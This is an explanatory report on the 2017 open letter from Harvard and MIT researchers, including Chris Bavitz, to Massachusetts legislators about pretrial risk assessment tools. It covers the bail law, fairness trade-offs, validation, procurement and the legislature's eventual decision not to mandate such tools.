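# Chris Bavitz and the 2017 open letter to Massachusetts legislators on pretrial risk assessment

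## What was Massachusetts deciding in 2017, and who wrote to its legislators?

On 9 November 2017, eleven researchers at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sent an open letter to the members of the Massachusetts legislature. Thirteen days earlier, the state Senate had passed a bill that would bring a risk assessment tool into the courts. Such a tool is a statistical instrument that turns facts about a defendant into a score or category for the likelihood of a future event, such as missing a court date. *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017) asked the state to study the subject and work out its policy first, ideally before any law made a tool compulsory and at the very least before anyone developed, bought or introduced one. The researchers did not ask for a ban, and wrote that such tools "may have a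 place" in criminal justice and might in some cases improve on existing practice. They objected that the Senate had treated a complicated matter in a cursory way.

The bill concerned the pretrial period, which runs from a person's arrest or charge to the end of the case, while the law presumes the person innocent. Early in that period, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home and on what terms. The judge can accept a promise to return, attach conditions such as a GPS bracelet, or set bail, which is money or another security that the defendant gives as a guarantee of coming back. Two months before the letter, the law professor Christopher Bavitz, one of its eleven signers, described the difficulty of this decision in *MA SJC Ruling on Bail Instructive Re* (Bavitz, 2017). He pointed out that jail does great damage to the livelihood and family of a person whom no court has convicted.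 Yet a defendant whom the judge releases may fail to return, or may harm a victim or someone else. The Massachusetts bail statute listed factors for the judge to consider, including the charge, the possible penalty, family ties, employment, mental illness and past convictions, but gave no formula for weighing them against each other.

### From recorded facts to a category

A risk assessment tool scores defendants with a formula. Suppose the police arrest Daniel, who is 22, for stealing a bicycle. He has one earlier conviction, for shoplifting, and he missed a court date in that case last year. Without a tool, the judge reads his record, listens to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, and forms a view. With a tool, an official first enters the facts about Daniel. If the tool adds two points for being under 23, one for a past conviction and three for a recent missed court date, he scores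 six out of ten.

Developers derive the weights from data on many past defendants. The data include each person's age and record, along with what happened next, and developers fit a model that estimates how strongly each fact is associated with that outcome. *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, describes this procedure and some of its variants. Many tools also use a questionnaire about matters such as work and education, but the Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation created, does not.

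A score of six means nothing until someone compares it with outcomes. If 25 in every 100 earlier defendants with six points missed a court date, somebody must still decide whether that counts as medium or high risk, and no statistical method can settle that. Barabas and colleagues call this decision "a matter of policy, not math". If the designers of Daniel's tool start the high category at six points, the judge may see the words "high risk" beside his name even though, based on the tool's figures, he will probably appear in court. A tool in the federal courts sorts defendants into five levels, and a judge might assume that the top level means a chance of 80 to 100 percent. According to The Appeal, fewer than 20 percent of the people in that level face a new charge while on release.

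The judge still makes the decision. He or she might release Daniel with a text message reminder, or require $500 in cash, which he may not have. Much depends on why Daniel missed court last year, but he gets his three points whatever the reason. "Failure to appear" means missing a required court date, whether the person left the state, forgot, or had nobody to look after his child. The Appeal reports that most people who miss court are not trying to avoid it.

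### Bail and danger after Brangan

Massachusetts law limited how judges could use such a category. On 25 August 2017 the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, had decided Brangan v. Commonwealth. Jahmal Brangan had been in a Hampden County jail since January 2014, after his arrest for armed robbery. Judges had set his cash bail at different amounts between $20,000 and $50,000, and he could not pay. The judge at his first trial had declared a mistrial because of improper conduct by the prosecution, and the retrial had not begun.

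The court ruled that a judge setting bail must consider what the defendant can afford. According to Justia's summary of *Brangan v. Commonwealth*, the judge may still set bail the defendant can't afford if other considerations outweigh the defendant's means. But a judge who sets an amount likely to keep a poor defendant in jail for a long time must explain, in writing or aloud on the record, how the judge arrived at the figure and why the risk of flight is so great that nothing less restrictive would do. The lower court had never explained why it rejected Brangan's own proposal of $5,000 and a GPS bracelet. He was entitled to a new bail decision.

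Brangan also restated a rule that bears more directly on risk assessment tools. Judges in Massachusetts could use bail only to secure a defendant's return to court. A judge who thought a defendant dangerous could consider that in setting other conditions of release, but could not raise the bail because of it. To keep someone in jail as a threat to others, prosecutors had to ask for a dangerousness hearing, a separate procedure under chapter 276, section 58A, of the state's laws that covered only certain serious charges. The Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Courtroom Practice Guide to Dangerousness Hearings* (2019) explains that in juvenile cases the judge needed clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep other people safe, and detention could last no more than 120 days.

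None of this was new law. The Boston Bar Association's *A Call for More Focused Advocacy Setting Bail After Brangan* credits the court with collecting existing principles and stating them clearly. But state senator Will Brownsberger (2017) reported in *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package*, a post he rewrote the following April, that many judges "confess in private" to setting cash bail by how dangerous a defendant seems to them. This is a politician's account of private conversations, and it doesn't show how often judges did this. If the account is even roughly right, a tool that combined the chance of a missed court date with the chance of a new arrest would have given judges a score to use in a practice the court had just called improper.

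Within eleven days of the ruling, Bavitz had connected it to risk assessment. He noted that the case, which had nothing to do with algorithms, showed that a judge must know which question a tool helps to answer and at which stage of the decision the law allows that answer to count. For Daniel, this means a judge setting the amount of his bail could lawfully consider a high score for failure to appear, but not a high score for new crime.

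### Senate Bill 2185

The Senate wanted its bill to rewrite bail law in light of Brangan, and the risk assessment tool was a small part of it. The idea was at least two years old, as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 1491* (2015) had already defined a "risk assessment tool". In September 2017, Will Brownsberger's *Major Provisions of An Act relative to criminal justice reform* (2017) outlined a wide package of reforms, covering bail, drug sentences, solitary confinement and the age of adulthood. It listed "more systematic risk-assessment" last of seven items on bail. The Senate's committee on Ways and Means reported its draft on 19 October, and the Senate passed the bill, with amendments, on the 27th.

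The bill's proposed section 58E of chapter 276 required pretrial services, a unit the bill would set up inside the state's probation office, to "create or choose a risk assessment tool" to help judges decide on release or detention. This duty was "subject to appropriation", so it depended on the legislature providing money. The section also required testing and validation in Massachusetts "to identify and eliminate unintended economic, race, gender or other bias". Validation means checking a tool's predictions against what happened, in the population where it is used.

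Barabas and colleagues quoted those two sentences and described the bill as a mandate. Other provisions support that description. Under the committee's draft, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to criminal justice reform* (2017), a judge "shall consult" the tool before ruling on release, once pretrial services had adopted one. The judge also had to consult it in a dangerousness hearing. The draft included safeguards that the signers did not quote. Pretrial services would give the results to the judge, the prosecution and the defence, and the courts would offer training on the tool and its scoring. An official who interviewed a defendant had to explain the right to refuse and avoid discussing the details of the charge.

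Two amendments from senators Friedman, Jehlen and Cyr gave outsiders access to information about the system. Amendment 146, *Availability of pretrial data*, made aggregate data on pretrial services public without identifying anyone. Amendment 147, *Pretrial risk assessment tool*, made information about any tool a public record, including its risk factors, the data behind them, the workings of any validation and the results of any audit for bias. The same information would be open to discovery, the process by which one side in a case obtains material from the other, so Daniel's lawyer could have asked for it. The amendment did not mention the weights or the source code by name. "Information about any risk assessment tool" is probably broad enough to include them, but a private vendor could have argued that it did not cover trade secrets.

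The largest gap concerned what the tool should predict. Section 58E called for "a risk assessment classification", in the singular, without specifying whether it should forecast failure to appear, flight, any new arrest or violent crime. Under the committee's draft, the judge was to consider the tool's results both when setting conditions to secure the defendant's return and when setting conditions to protect other people. The draft kept cash bail tied to appearance, as Brangan required, but it did not require separate scores for the two purposes, so a judge could have had only one category to apply to both legal questions.

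Section 58E also did not define bias or set a limit on how much of it a tool could show and still pass. It set no timetable for repeating the validation and gave no outside body a role in it. It did not specify who would set the cutoff between medium and high risk. Pretrial services could build a tool or choose an existing one, and the only condition on a purchase was the disclosure that Amendment 147 required. Legislatures often leave some of this detail to agencies, but section 58E did not direct pretrial services to settle these questions before choosing a tool.

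The Massachusetts Bail Fund, a charity that posts bail for people who cannot afford it, opposed having a risk assessment tool at all. In a comment under Brownsberger's post, one of its volunteers wrote that the fund had posted bail for almost 800 people since 2013 and that, with nearly 300 of the cases closed, only 10 people had forfeited the money. On this view, the state had no failure-to-appear problem for a tool to solve. The forfeiture rate, about 3 percent, is low, but it covers only people the fund had helped and cannot be applied to all defendants. Still, nobody had to establish the base rate, the share of defendants who miss court, before choosing a tool. The bill provided for annual reports on appearance rates, but these would come from the new unit once it was running.

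### The eleven signers

The House of Representatives was still considering its own reforms when the letter arrived, with advice in five areas ranging from bias to procurement. Its eleven signers knew a great deal about algorithms and technology law. Three were professors at Harvard Law School: Bavitz, Urs Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain, who also held a chair in computer science. Cynthia Dwork was a professor of computer science at Harvard, and Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer, was an Institute Professor at MIT. Joichi Ito directed the MIT Media Lab, where Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Madars Virza were research scientists. Ryan Budish was assistant research director at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, and Kira Hessekiel was a project coordinator there. Judging by the titles they gave, none of the signers was a criminologist or worked for a court or probation service.

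Most of the signers belonged to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint research programme that the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center began in 2017. It also included a philanthropic fund, and some of its work concerned AI and justice. The signers mentioned the programme in a footnote to identify themselves, but all of them, including Bavitz, wrote in their "individual capacities", so the letter did not commit MIT or Harvard to its views.

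Bavitz came to the subject from media law. He had been a litigator and then a senior lawyer at the record company EMI before he joined Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic in 2008, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Christopher T. Bavitz*. The clinic provides free legal services on matters involving technology and social justice. By 2017 he was its managing director and the WilmerHale Clinical Professor of Law. His practice centred on intellectual property and media, especially music, while his research at the Berkman Klein Center extended to the governance of algorithms. He wrote about Brangan as part of that research, while the center's lawyers and technologists were trying to match technical concepts to legal standards.

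He was also one of the letter's drafters. The description of a Harvard podcast episode with Bavitz as the guest, Radio Berkman's *When a Bot is the Judge* (2017), published on 29 November, says he "helped draft" it. The description does not name the other drafters or an organiser, and his place near the top of the list of signers does not indicate his role, because the list is alphabetical. The letter's advice to keep different kinds of risk apart closely resembles his September post, but any of the ten other signers could have written that passage. His part in a second letter, of February 2018, is even less clear, because the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators re* (2018) records only that he and two colleagues "joined" it.

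## What did the letter recommend, and does its reasoning hold?

Barabas and colleagues conceded that a tool might do better than the status quo "in some cases, and by some measures", but they did not name the cases or the measures. They preferred a study before any mandate but would accept one before the choice of a tool. The legislature could have met the weaker request by keeping section 58E and postponing that choice until a study was complete. The following February, most of the signers, including Barabas and Bavitz, took a harder line. They wrote in *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* that the right approach "is not a mandate in favor of adoption".

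The November letter rests on the claim that a tool's success depends on the details of its design and use, so its recommendations address those details in five areas.

### Bias

The signers asked the state to develop fairness criteria, write rules for proxy variables, and set guidelines for data so that a tool suits the local population. A proxy variable is a seemingly neutral fact, such as housing status, that correlates with race, class or another protected trait. The Senate bill's only sentence on these matters required tests "to identify and eliminate" bias.

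A numerical example shows why one sentence was not enough. Suppose a court uses a tool on two groups of 1,000 defendants. In Group A, 200 people will miss a court date, a base rate of 20 percent. In Group B, 400 will. In each group, the tool marks 60 percent of the people who will miss court as high risk, and 60 percent of the people it marks do miss court, so it seems to treat the groups alike.

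| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss court | 200 | 400 |
| Will attend | 800 | 600 |
| Marked high risk, will miss court | 120 | 240 |
| Marked high risk, will attend | 80 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 160 of 600 = 26.7% |

The false positive rate is the share of people marked high risk among those for whom the event does not occur. Among people who would have come to every hearing, those in Group B are more than two and a half times as likely to be marked high risk as those in Group A.

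No flaw in the tool causes this gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities constrain each other:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people marked high risk who miss court. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who miss court but were not marked high risk. In both groups PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4, so the last two terms multiply to 0.4. The first term is 0.25 in Group A and 0.67 in Group B, so the false positive rate is 10 percent in Group A and 26.7 percent in Group B.

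Massachusetts could also require a 10 percent false positive rate for Group B, but it would have to give something up. If the label must still mean a 60 percent chance of missing court, the tool can mark only 150 people in Group B, including 90 of the 400 who miss court. To still mark 240 of those 400, the tool would have to become more accurate for Group B, and the label would then mean an 80 percent chance of missing court in Group B but 60 percent in Group A. Chouldechova found the same trade-off in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom officials had scored with a commercial tool called COMPAS. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. To equalize the false positive rates while keeping the label's meaning the same for both groups, the tool would have had to fail to mark about 70 percent of the black defendants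 who reoffended.

The signers cited her paper, but they described the problem as "intrinsic tradeoffs between fairness and accuracy". Her result concerns a conflict between two kinds of fairness. The difference matters to a legislator, who might otherwise conclude that the state can achieve fairness by accepting a less accurate tool. A state that accepted one would still have to choose which kind of fairness it wanted.

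The signers' wording better fits another paper they cited, *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017). Berk and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness, some of which are incompatible with each other and some with accuracy. Accuracy suffers when a developer drops or discounts a fact that helps predict the outcome, and courts then needlessly detain more people and wrongly release more. The conflicts disappear if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, which almost never happens.

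Berk and colleagues also show how large the gaps can be. Using data on 20,000 people at arraignment, they tuned a model so that its forecasts of no violent arrest were about equally reliable for both races, correct 93 percent of the time for black defendants and 94 percent for white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, the model wrongly classed 24 percent of black defendants and 2 percent of white defendants as violent. An agency could cite the first pair of figures as proof of fairness while a critic cited the second as proof of bias. The Senate's instruction to "eliminate" bias gave no way to choose between these measures, so pretrial services could have picked whichever test its tool passed. The signers were right to object to this, and they could have made a stronger case.

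Restricting proxy variables can make a tool less accurate. The signers pointed to California, where legislators were considering whether to remove housing and employment status from risk assessments, and suggested that Massachusetts do similar work before adopting a tool. Officials in the jurisdiction that Berk and colleagues studied had excluded race and zip code. But a criminal record can also carry earlier unfair treatment into a score, and few tools could predict much without one. The signers asked for rules on "ethically handling" proxies, which allows a state to keep some of them, but they offered no test for deciding which. Judges may also consider facts that a tool leaves out. The Massachusetts Legislature's committee draft told them to consider employment records and any history of mental illness alongside the tool's result.

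Local data would still leave a problem that the signers didn't raise. Developers who want to predict crime usually have to work from arrests, and Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in the FBI's figures for 2015. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, a fairness test on those data can mislead. Movva (2021) goes further in *Fairness Deconstructed*, arguing that arrest data describe how the police deal with different groups, and that developers wrongly read them as fixed traits of individuals. The problem is probably less serious for missed court dates, which the court records itself.

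### Validation

The Senate bill required validation in Massachusetts and called for one "uniform" tool for adults across the state. The letter went further and recommended compulsory checks in each jurisdiction to compare predictions with what happened, along with regular tests of error rates by race, gender and other protected traits. Researchers would get access to the data and algorithms needed for this work, some of which Amendment 147 already made public. An independent group, possibly a standing commission of statisticians, criminologists and pretrial and probation workers, would review the checks on a regular schedule. The letter gave "bi-annual" as an example, which can mean twice a year or every two years.

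The reasoning here is sound. A formula that fits a large pool of cases may fit one county badly. According to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, the Public Safety Assessment was developed using about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, and the New Mexico county still had to find out how well it worked there. A tool can also go out of date once its scores influence judges' decisions. Berk and colleagues point out that the older data then describe decisions judges no longer make, so developers need to update their results with recent cases. A single validation before launch, which would have satisfied the Senate bill, can't detect that later change.

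The signers were less careful about what to check predictions against. They gave "re-conviction and failure to appear" as examples of outcomes, yet many tools forecast arrests. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation that sets the rules for the tool's users, counts a citation or summons as a new arrest. Many arrests do not end in conviction, so an auditor who compared forecasts of arrest with later convictions would conclude that the tool exaggerated risk. Whichever outcome the auditor uses, the data will also be incomplete, because a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have come back.

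### Use in court and the meaning of "high risk"

The signers' claim that risk categories are "a matter of policy, not math" can be expressed in numbers. Of past defendants with the same score as Daniel, the 22-year-old in the earlier example, 25 in every 100 missed court. Whether this makes him high risk depends on how many times worse it is to miss a real risk than to raise a false alarm. If that ratio is k, the expected harm is 0.25 × k from leaving Daniel unmarked and 0.75 × 1 from marking him as high risk. In general, the court should mark a defendant as high risk when the chance of the event is greater than 1/(1 + k).

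Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio from 2.6 to more than 15 for tools that predict reoffending. If k is 2.6, the line falls at about 28 percent and Daniel is below it. If k is 15, the line falls at about 6 percent and Daniel, with the same data, is far above it. Choosing k means deciding how many people like him the state should burden to prevent one missed hearing, and the signers were right that a software developer should not make that decision unnoticed.

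They feared that prosecutors, defendants and judges would put too much weight on a number from a computer, and that a label would influence how the public saw a case. Wording alone can have some of this effect. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for tools to state the likelihood of success on release, so the judge would be told that Daniel has a 75 percent chance of attending.

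The letter first recommended continual, mandatory training for everyone in the system. The Senate bill only made training available, and only to judges and other officials who decide on release. The signers also wanted records that would let auditors examine and adjust a tool's categories over time, and an explanation of what the categories meant whenever the tool changed. The bill's annual reports would have helped with an audit, but the bill did not require anyone to record how scores affected decisions.

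They also asked for a consistent framework for interpreting the scores, updated as research showed which release conditions reduce which risks. The bill let pretrial services recommend conditions in each case but set no such framework. The request was practical, since McLean County, Illinois, had introduced the Public Safety Assessment together with a "Decision Making Framework" in January 2016 (*Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL*, 2025). Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research likewise tells users, in *How the PSA Works*, to develop a local table of release conditions to go with the scores. Such a table puts the policy choice in writing, so a legislature or defence lawyer can dispute it.

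One of the letter's requests conflicted with the Senate bill. The signers wanted a funded pretrial agency separate from probation and corrections, but the bill put pretrial services inside the probation office. The only reason the signers gave was that someone must supervise the additional people on release, which justifies more staff but not a separate agency. They could have argued that an office that chooses, runs and tests a tool has an interest in finding that it works.

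### Missed dates, flight and new crime

The signers distinguished among the risks that a defendant will miss a hearing, flee the jurisdiction, or commit a new crime. Each may require different facts to predict and a different response from the court. The signers contrasted a defendant likely to miss court because of mental illness with one likely to commit a violent crime. A single "high risk" label could cover both, but the first may need treatment or a reminder, and the second a dangerousness hearing.

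The bill's single classification was open to this objection and also fitted badly with the rest of the committee draft, which had separate lists of conditions for securing a defendant's return and for protecting other people. A judge could impose a condition from either list only if it was reasonably necessary for that list's purpose.

The signers also asserted, without a citation, that most pretrial tools did not adequately separate the risks. At least one prominent tool did much of what they wanted. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out separate scales for failure to appear and new criminal activity, and a separate flag for violence. Daniel would get three of seven points for failure to appear, one for his conviction and two for last year's missed court date. He would get four of 13 for new criminal activity, assuming his shoplifting was a misdemeanour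 and brought no jail sentence. The tool's current rules, in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), forbid users to combine the scores.

The Public Safety Assessment still puts forgetting a hearing and leaving the state on the same scale. The Berkman Klein Center's *Technical flaws of pretrial risk assessments raise grave concerns* (2019) summarises a 2019 statement in which 27 researchers made a similar complaint, that many tools defined flight and danger too broadly. Redesigning the report would not be enough to separate forgetting a hearing from leaving the state, because a developer would also need records of why people missed court.

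### Building or buying

The bill let pretrial services either build a tool or buy one. The signers leaned towards public development, citing the many local governments that bought electronic voting machines after the disputed presidential election of 2000. Nearly twenty years later, the signers wrote, many of those governments were stuck in contracts with a handful of vendors whose machines were unreliable. Some vendors claimed intellectual property rights that hindered audits. The money already spent and the work of changing established procedures discouraged governments from leaving.

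The comparison fits a tool like COMPAS. Movva describes its vendor, Northpointe, as evasive about how the tool works, and a defendant cannot easily contest a score whose formula is secret. The comparison fits the Public Safety Assessment much less well. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation had published the weights the year before the letter, and anyone with a defendant's record could work out the points on paper. But a court that adopted it would build forms, training and release rules around it, so replacing it could be costly even without a secret formula or an expensive machine.

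Openness alone may not meet the signers' own standard. They insisted that the state deploy a technological aid only if it was "transparent, auditable, and improvable by the state". The 2022 rules for the Public Safety Assessment require users to calculate its scores from all nine of its factors, so a state that considered one factor an unfair proxy could not drop it and still comply.

The comparison also fails because an audit can't check a risk assessment tool the way it checks a voting machine. An auditor can verify a voting machine's total by counting paper ballots. Daniel's case alone can't show whether the tool's estimate of 25 percent is sound, because he may attend even if it is. To test the tool, an auditor needs the outcomes of many defendants, broken down by group, and source code doesn't contain those. Public development alone would not help, since a state agency can also build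 a biased tool.

If Massachusetts did buy a risk assessment tool, the signers wanted binding procurement rules so that officials could not choose on cost or efficiency alone and vendors' commercial interests would not override due process. They welcomed Amendment 147 and suggested going further, citing a New York City proposal that would make agencies publish the source code of certain algorithms and let people run their own data through them. Letting people run their own data is particularly useful because an outsider could change one fact about an imaginary defendant and see how it affected the score.

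### What the signers left open

The letter told Massachusetts to develop fairness criteria but did not recommend a specific one. There is a good case for leaving that choice open. Berk and colleagues argue that such choices are "matters of values and law" for the political process, and experts disagree about them. For example, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. Still, the signers could have told legislators that they would have to choose and what each choice would sacrifice, which their one sentence on tradeoffs did not do.

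They also did not propose comparing the tools with judges working without one, although they had conceded that a tool might do better. Chouldechova, whose paper they cited as evidence of bias, notes at its end that statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgment, and warns against abandoning them over bad headlines. Judges can be opaque too. *Open the Jail Cell Doors, HAL* (2018), by a former Legal Aid lawyer, describes a New York judge's assumptions about flight as a "proprietary black box". While Massachusetts studied the question, its judges would go on setting bail as before, and the letter does not estimate how much that delay might harm defendants or the public.

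The signers also did not identify a result that should lead the state to reject a tool. Their conditions for deployment concern access and control, so a tool with an open formula could meet all of them and still predict poorly. The definition of "validate" in a later California law, Senate Bill 36, is far more precise than the Massachusetts bill, but it also sets no level of error or bias at which a tool fails. The definition, quoted in the Sacramento County Probation Department's *SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2022), requires counties to measure how accurately a tool predicts missed court dates and new offences, and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. An auditor in Massachusetts who found false positive rates of 10 percent in one group and 26.7 percent in another would have had no rule, in the bill or the letter, for deciding whether the courts could keep using the tool.

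## What did the legislature do, and how much was due to the letter?

The legislature set up a commission to study risk assessment instead of enacting the Senate's mandate, and in December 2019 the commission advised against using it. That is close to what Barabas, Bavitz and their co-signers had asked for. But the House had left risk assessment out of its own bill three days before the letter appeared.

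### The House bill

On 6 November 2017 the House Committee on Ways and Means released its text, *Amendment H.4011* (Massachusetts House of Representatives, 2017). Its bail sections did little more than write Brangan's rules on affordable bail into the statutes. The Massachusetts Bail Fund, which opposed the Senate's plan, told its supporters that the House had made "no substantial changes to the bail laws".

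An order of the Massachusetts Legislature required members to file amendments before 5 p.m. on Thursday 9 November, the date of the letter. Amendment 187 would have required a risk assessment tool for setting bail, so a mandate was still possible in the House. Amendment 187 probably failed, since Brownsberger later described the House bill as a codification of Brangan. Representative Livingstone of Boston and other members filed Amendment 150, which proposed a commission on bail.

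The House adopted Amendment 150 on the floor on 14 November, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's journal. It became section 80A of the bill that the House passed (Massachusetts House of Representatives, *House No. 4043*, 2017). The commission would have 19 members and report by 1 December 2018. Its first task would be to evaluate "the potential to use risk assessment factors" in bail decisions. It would also look at abolishing cash bail, at release conditions, and at unequal treatment by race and gender.

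The letter is unlikely to have inspired this amendment, because the filing deadline left Livingstone only hours to read the letter and draft a response. He had also been working on the subject since at least January 2017, when he and Representative Rogers of Cambridge presented the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *House No. 3120* (2017), a bill to reform pretrial procedure. Brownsberger was among its petitioners.

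The letter could still have affected the wording. The House adopted many amendments to this bill "as changed", and when the Bail Fund described Amendment 150 before the vote, it mentioned a review of bail policy and data but not risk assessment. Someone might have added risk assessment in the five days after the letter came out. But the omission is weak evidence, because the fund was summarizing two amendments in one line.

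The only other part of the House bill that dealt with risk assessment was section 2C, which created a 16-member board to oversee criminal justice data. Among other duties, the board would review whether agencies and courts were following policies to ensure that risk assessments predicted accurately across race, ethnicity and gender. Two members would be experts in data and one an expert in bias. The board was closer to the letter's idea of a standing group of outside reviewers than anything in the Senate's section 58E, but it covered much more than bail and most of its seats went to officials.

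### The second letter and the final law

The two bills then went to a conference committee, a group of legislators from both chambers who reconcile the two versions. Brownsberger was one of its six members, according to a 2018 letter from the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, *Recommendations to the Conference Committee on Criminal Justice Reform*.

The researchers' follow-up letter reached the legislature in February, while the committee was at work. It had ten signers, including Mason Kortz of the Cyberlaw Clinic. Cynthia Dwork and Ronald Rivest did not sign this time. According to the clinic, its student Cullen O'Keefe helped prepare the letter.

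Barabas and colleagues opposed a mandate more firmly, arguing that the technology was changing very fast, that people poorly understood the tools and their consequences, and that the effects could reach far into the rest of the criminal justice system. They also warned that "institutional inertia" might make a tool hard to abandon.

The point about inertia is the best of these, because it makes adopting a bad tool a worse mistake than waiting too long. A state can still adopt a tool after a delay, but it may keep using a bad one for years. The point about fast-changing technology is weaker, since tools such as the Public Safety Assessment are simple enough to score on paper.

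By February the conferees also had an easy way to agree, because the House had already passed Section 80A, which proposed a study. In November the signers had asked legislators to rethink a Senate plan, but the follow-up letter only asked the conferees to choose one chamber's approach over the other's.

In April, the legislature passed the resulting law, chapter 69 of the Acts of 2018. It did not require a risk assessment tool. The conferees kept the House's version of Brangan and added a duty for judges. If a judge sets bail that a defendant can't afford and that will probably mean long detention, the judge must also explain why the state's interest in bail outweighs the harm to the defendant and their family.

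They also cut pretrial services down to two tasks, which Brownsberger quotes from the law: developing programmes to reduce unnecessary detention and reminding defendants of their court dates. Daniel, the 22-year-old in the earlier example, would get a text message reminder instead of a risk score. This departed from the letter, whose signers had wanted a funded agency separate from probation. Brownsberger expected one person to oversee the work with existing resources and no new division.

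Section 220 of the law, which set up the commission, comes almost word for word from Livingstone's amendment. It even repeats the amendment's mistake of specifying 19 members but listing seats for only 17. The commission's final report names 17 people.

### What the commission decided

The Bail Reform Special Commission's *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* is dated 31 December 2019, six months after the original deadline. Four of the six conferees, including Brownsberger, sat on the commission. Two outside experts briefed it on risk assessment: Gina Vincent of the University of Massachusetts Medical School, and Colin Doyle, a staff attorney at Harvard Law School and a co-author of the 2019 researchers' statement on the technical flaws of such tools.

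The commission argued mainly that Massachusetts did not have the problems that lead other places to adopt a tool, which are usually inconsistent bail decisions and crowded jails. In Massachusetts, 12.6 percent of defendants failed to appear in fiscal year 2018. In 2016, about 9 percent of defendants in the District Court and the Boston Municipal Court went to jail before trial because of a judge's decision, and 86 percent of those released made every court date. The commission concluded that judges "appear to be making good determinations".

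These figures give the base rate, which the Senate bill had not required. Risk can still vary a great deal between defendants when the average is low, so the low average does not show that a tool would be useless. Daniel's 25 percent chance of missing court would be about twice the state average. The commission also called appearance rates "comparatively high" without giving a rate for any other state.

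The arithmetic gives a better argument for its conclusion. In Group A of the earlier example, the tool catches 60 percent of the people who will miss court and wrongly marks 10 percent of those who will attend. If 20 percent of defendants miss court, 60 percent of the people the tool marks as high risk will do so. If only 12.6 percent miss court, then out of 1,000 defendants the tool marks about 76 of the 126 who will miss court and about 87 of the 874 who will attend, so more than half of the people labelled high risk would have come to every hearing.

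The 12.6 percent figure is uncertain. Massachusetts courts record a "default" when a defendant misses a hearing, but they may also record one when a person fails to pay a fine on time, or misses a date in one court because another county is holding him. The commission reported that existing records made these cases hard to tell apart, and asked for separate labels. The ambiguity matters even more for a tool than for a state average. If Daniel's default last year was for an unpaid fine, a tool that relied on the record would still give him three points for missing court.

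The commission reasoned that courts deciding on bail could use a tool that predicts only missed court dates, but not one that predicts crime. The same legal argument appears in Bavitz's post on Brangan.

This is right about the amount of bail. It is too broad if it also covers other conditions of release, because Brangan lets a judge consider danger when setting those, as the commission acknowledges in a footnote. The commission did not examine dangerousness hearings, which it considered outside its remit, so it did not address the use of risk assessments in them, which the Senate committee's draft would have required.

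It listed three further objections to the tools themselves. Many rely on arrest data, which may be biased. A study published by the news organisation ProPublica found that one tool overestimated the risk of reoffending among black defendants and underestimated it among white defendants. The methods of many commercial tools are secret, so defence lawyers struggle to challenge the results and courts struggle to correct them.

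Like the commission, Barabas and colleagues had objected to secrecy and wanted the different risks kept apart, but they had not raised the problem with arrest data or argued from the state's appearance rate. The commission was less careful about bias than they were. It reported the ProPublica finding without mentioning that a tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, which the letter had at least touched on. The commission's objection to secrecy also does not apply to every tool. It described New Jersey's use of the Public Safety Assessment elsewhere in its report, but did not consider that this tool has a published formula and a separate scale for failure to appear.

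The commission also did not compare the bias of tools with the bias of judges, although it had figures on judges. In the seventeen months after Brangan, courts set bail for 15.4 percent of white defendants and 18.4 percent of non-white defendants. When courts set bail, it exceeded $5,000 for 11.3 percent of white defendants and 19.1 percent of non-white defendants. These figures are not adjusted for differences in charges or criminal records, which might explain part of the gap. The commission recommended more data and more training to address the problem, but did not ask whether a tool would narrow or widen the gap.

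Other court figures bear on the fear that judges were using bail to hold people they thought dangerous. The share of defendants held because they had not paid bail fell from 7.8 percent before Brangan to 6.9 percent after it. Over the same period, the share held without bail rose from 3.0 to 3.7 percent. Prosecutors may have started asking for dangerousness hearings in cases where judges had once set high bail, but the commission did not test this. It described the overall pattern as largely unchanged and asked for data on those hearings.

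The commission finally declined to recommend risk assessment tools "at this time". It also declined to recommend abolishing cash bail, a change that states often pair with a tool. It did not take up the policy work that the letter's signers had wanted done first, such as setting fairness criteria, rules for proxy variables and conditions for buying a tool. The commission had little reason to do this work once it had decided against tools, but that left a later legislature without it.

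### The case for crediting the letter

Brownsberger, who had defended the original plan, gives the most direct evidence about the Senate's change of mind. When a Bail Fund volunteer objected under his post, he replied that the fund was "missing the boat" on pretrial services. By April 2018 he had changed his view, writing that there had been "a continuing drum beat of negative feedback" from people the senators had expected to support them. The feedback persuaded the senators that their new "road map" for bail decisions could lead judges to impose many more conditions on people who had not been convicted. With no time to vet an alternative, the conferees went back to the existing statute.

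The tool was one part of that road map, so it may have been dropped with the rest. In his explanation, Brownsberger discusses release conditions and does not mention algorithms, the letter or any of its signers. The people he had expected to support the plan could have included researchers at Harvard and MIT, but the description fits the advocacy groups at least as well.

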